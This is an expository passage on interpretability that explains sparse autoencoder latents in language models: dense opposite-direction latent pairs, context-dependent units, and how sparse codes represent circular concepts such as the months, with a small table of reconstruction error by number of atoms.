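Some concepts, such as size, need two non-negative units, one for each end of the scale, and language-model autoencoders seem to learn such pairs. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied units that are active for more than 10 per cent of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. Many came in pairs that pointed in nearly opposite directions. Most units active for more than 30 per cent of tokens had a partner with which their cosine similarity was below −0.9.

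These frequently active units reflect structure in the model's activations, not only poor training. When Sun and colleagues removed the units' directions from the activations and trained a new autoencoder, it learned almost no such units. Removing the directions of an equal number of rarely active units didn't have this effect. Some of the frequent units tracked a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, and others its part of speech. This information is relevant to nearly every token, so a method that relies on every feature being rare is poorly suited to it. The remedy for opposite pairs is to subtract one unit's activation from the other's and treat the result as a single score.

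Other pairs had no fixed meaning. In one text, the two units of a pair seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another, healthcare from a press conference. To test this, Sun and colleagues increased the activity of one unit while the model continued a text, then asked another language model which unit's examples the continuation resembled. For this pair, the answer was unclear in 4 per cent of cases when the examples came from the same text and in 71 per cent when they came from other texts. The units may track whichever topic is current, so a list of their top examples would be misleading. GloVe vectors don't depend on context, so their sparse codes can't have units of this kind.

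Word embeddings can contain concepts that vary along a curve, such as the circle of months that Karkada and colleagues found. If a sparse code must represent each month with only one atom, its average error depends on how many atoms are spaced evenly around the circle.

| Atoms on the circle | Average share of squared length lost |
|---|---|
| 4 | 18% |
| 12 | 2.3% |
| 24 | 0.6% |

With twelve atoms, each month can have its own, and each atom has a clear meaning. But the code doesn't show that January is closer to February than to August, because no two months share an active atom. The concept "time of year" has split into twelve, and for a continuous quantity such as the day of the year, more atoms would keep improving the fit. A surface needs even more atoms than a curve, because halving the spacing in both directions takes about four times as many.

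Four atoms at right angles can reconstruct the whole circle exactly if two atoms may be active at once. If they point towards January, April, July and October, the January atom is active from November to March, most strongly in January, and looks like an atom for winter. But the reconstruction stays exact if all four atoms rotate together by any angle. After a rotation of 45 degrees, each new atom has a cosine of only 0.71 with the nearest old one. Two training runs could therefore produce atoms with different apparent meanings from the same circle, which may explain some of the disagreement between seeds.

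One remedy is to interpret groups of atoms instead of single ones. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Engels, Liao and colleagues clustered atoms with similar directions, examined what each cluster reconstructs, and found circles for the days of the week and the months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Twelve atoms around a circle are easy to group by direction because neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.87. Four atoms at right angles are harder to group because no two of them point in similar directions, so one would have to notice instead that they tend to be active for related words.
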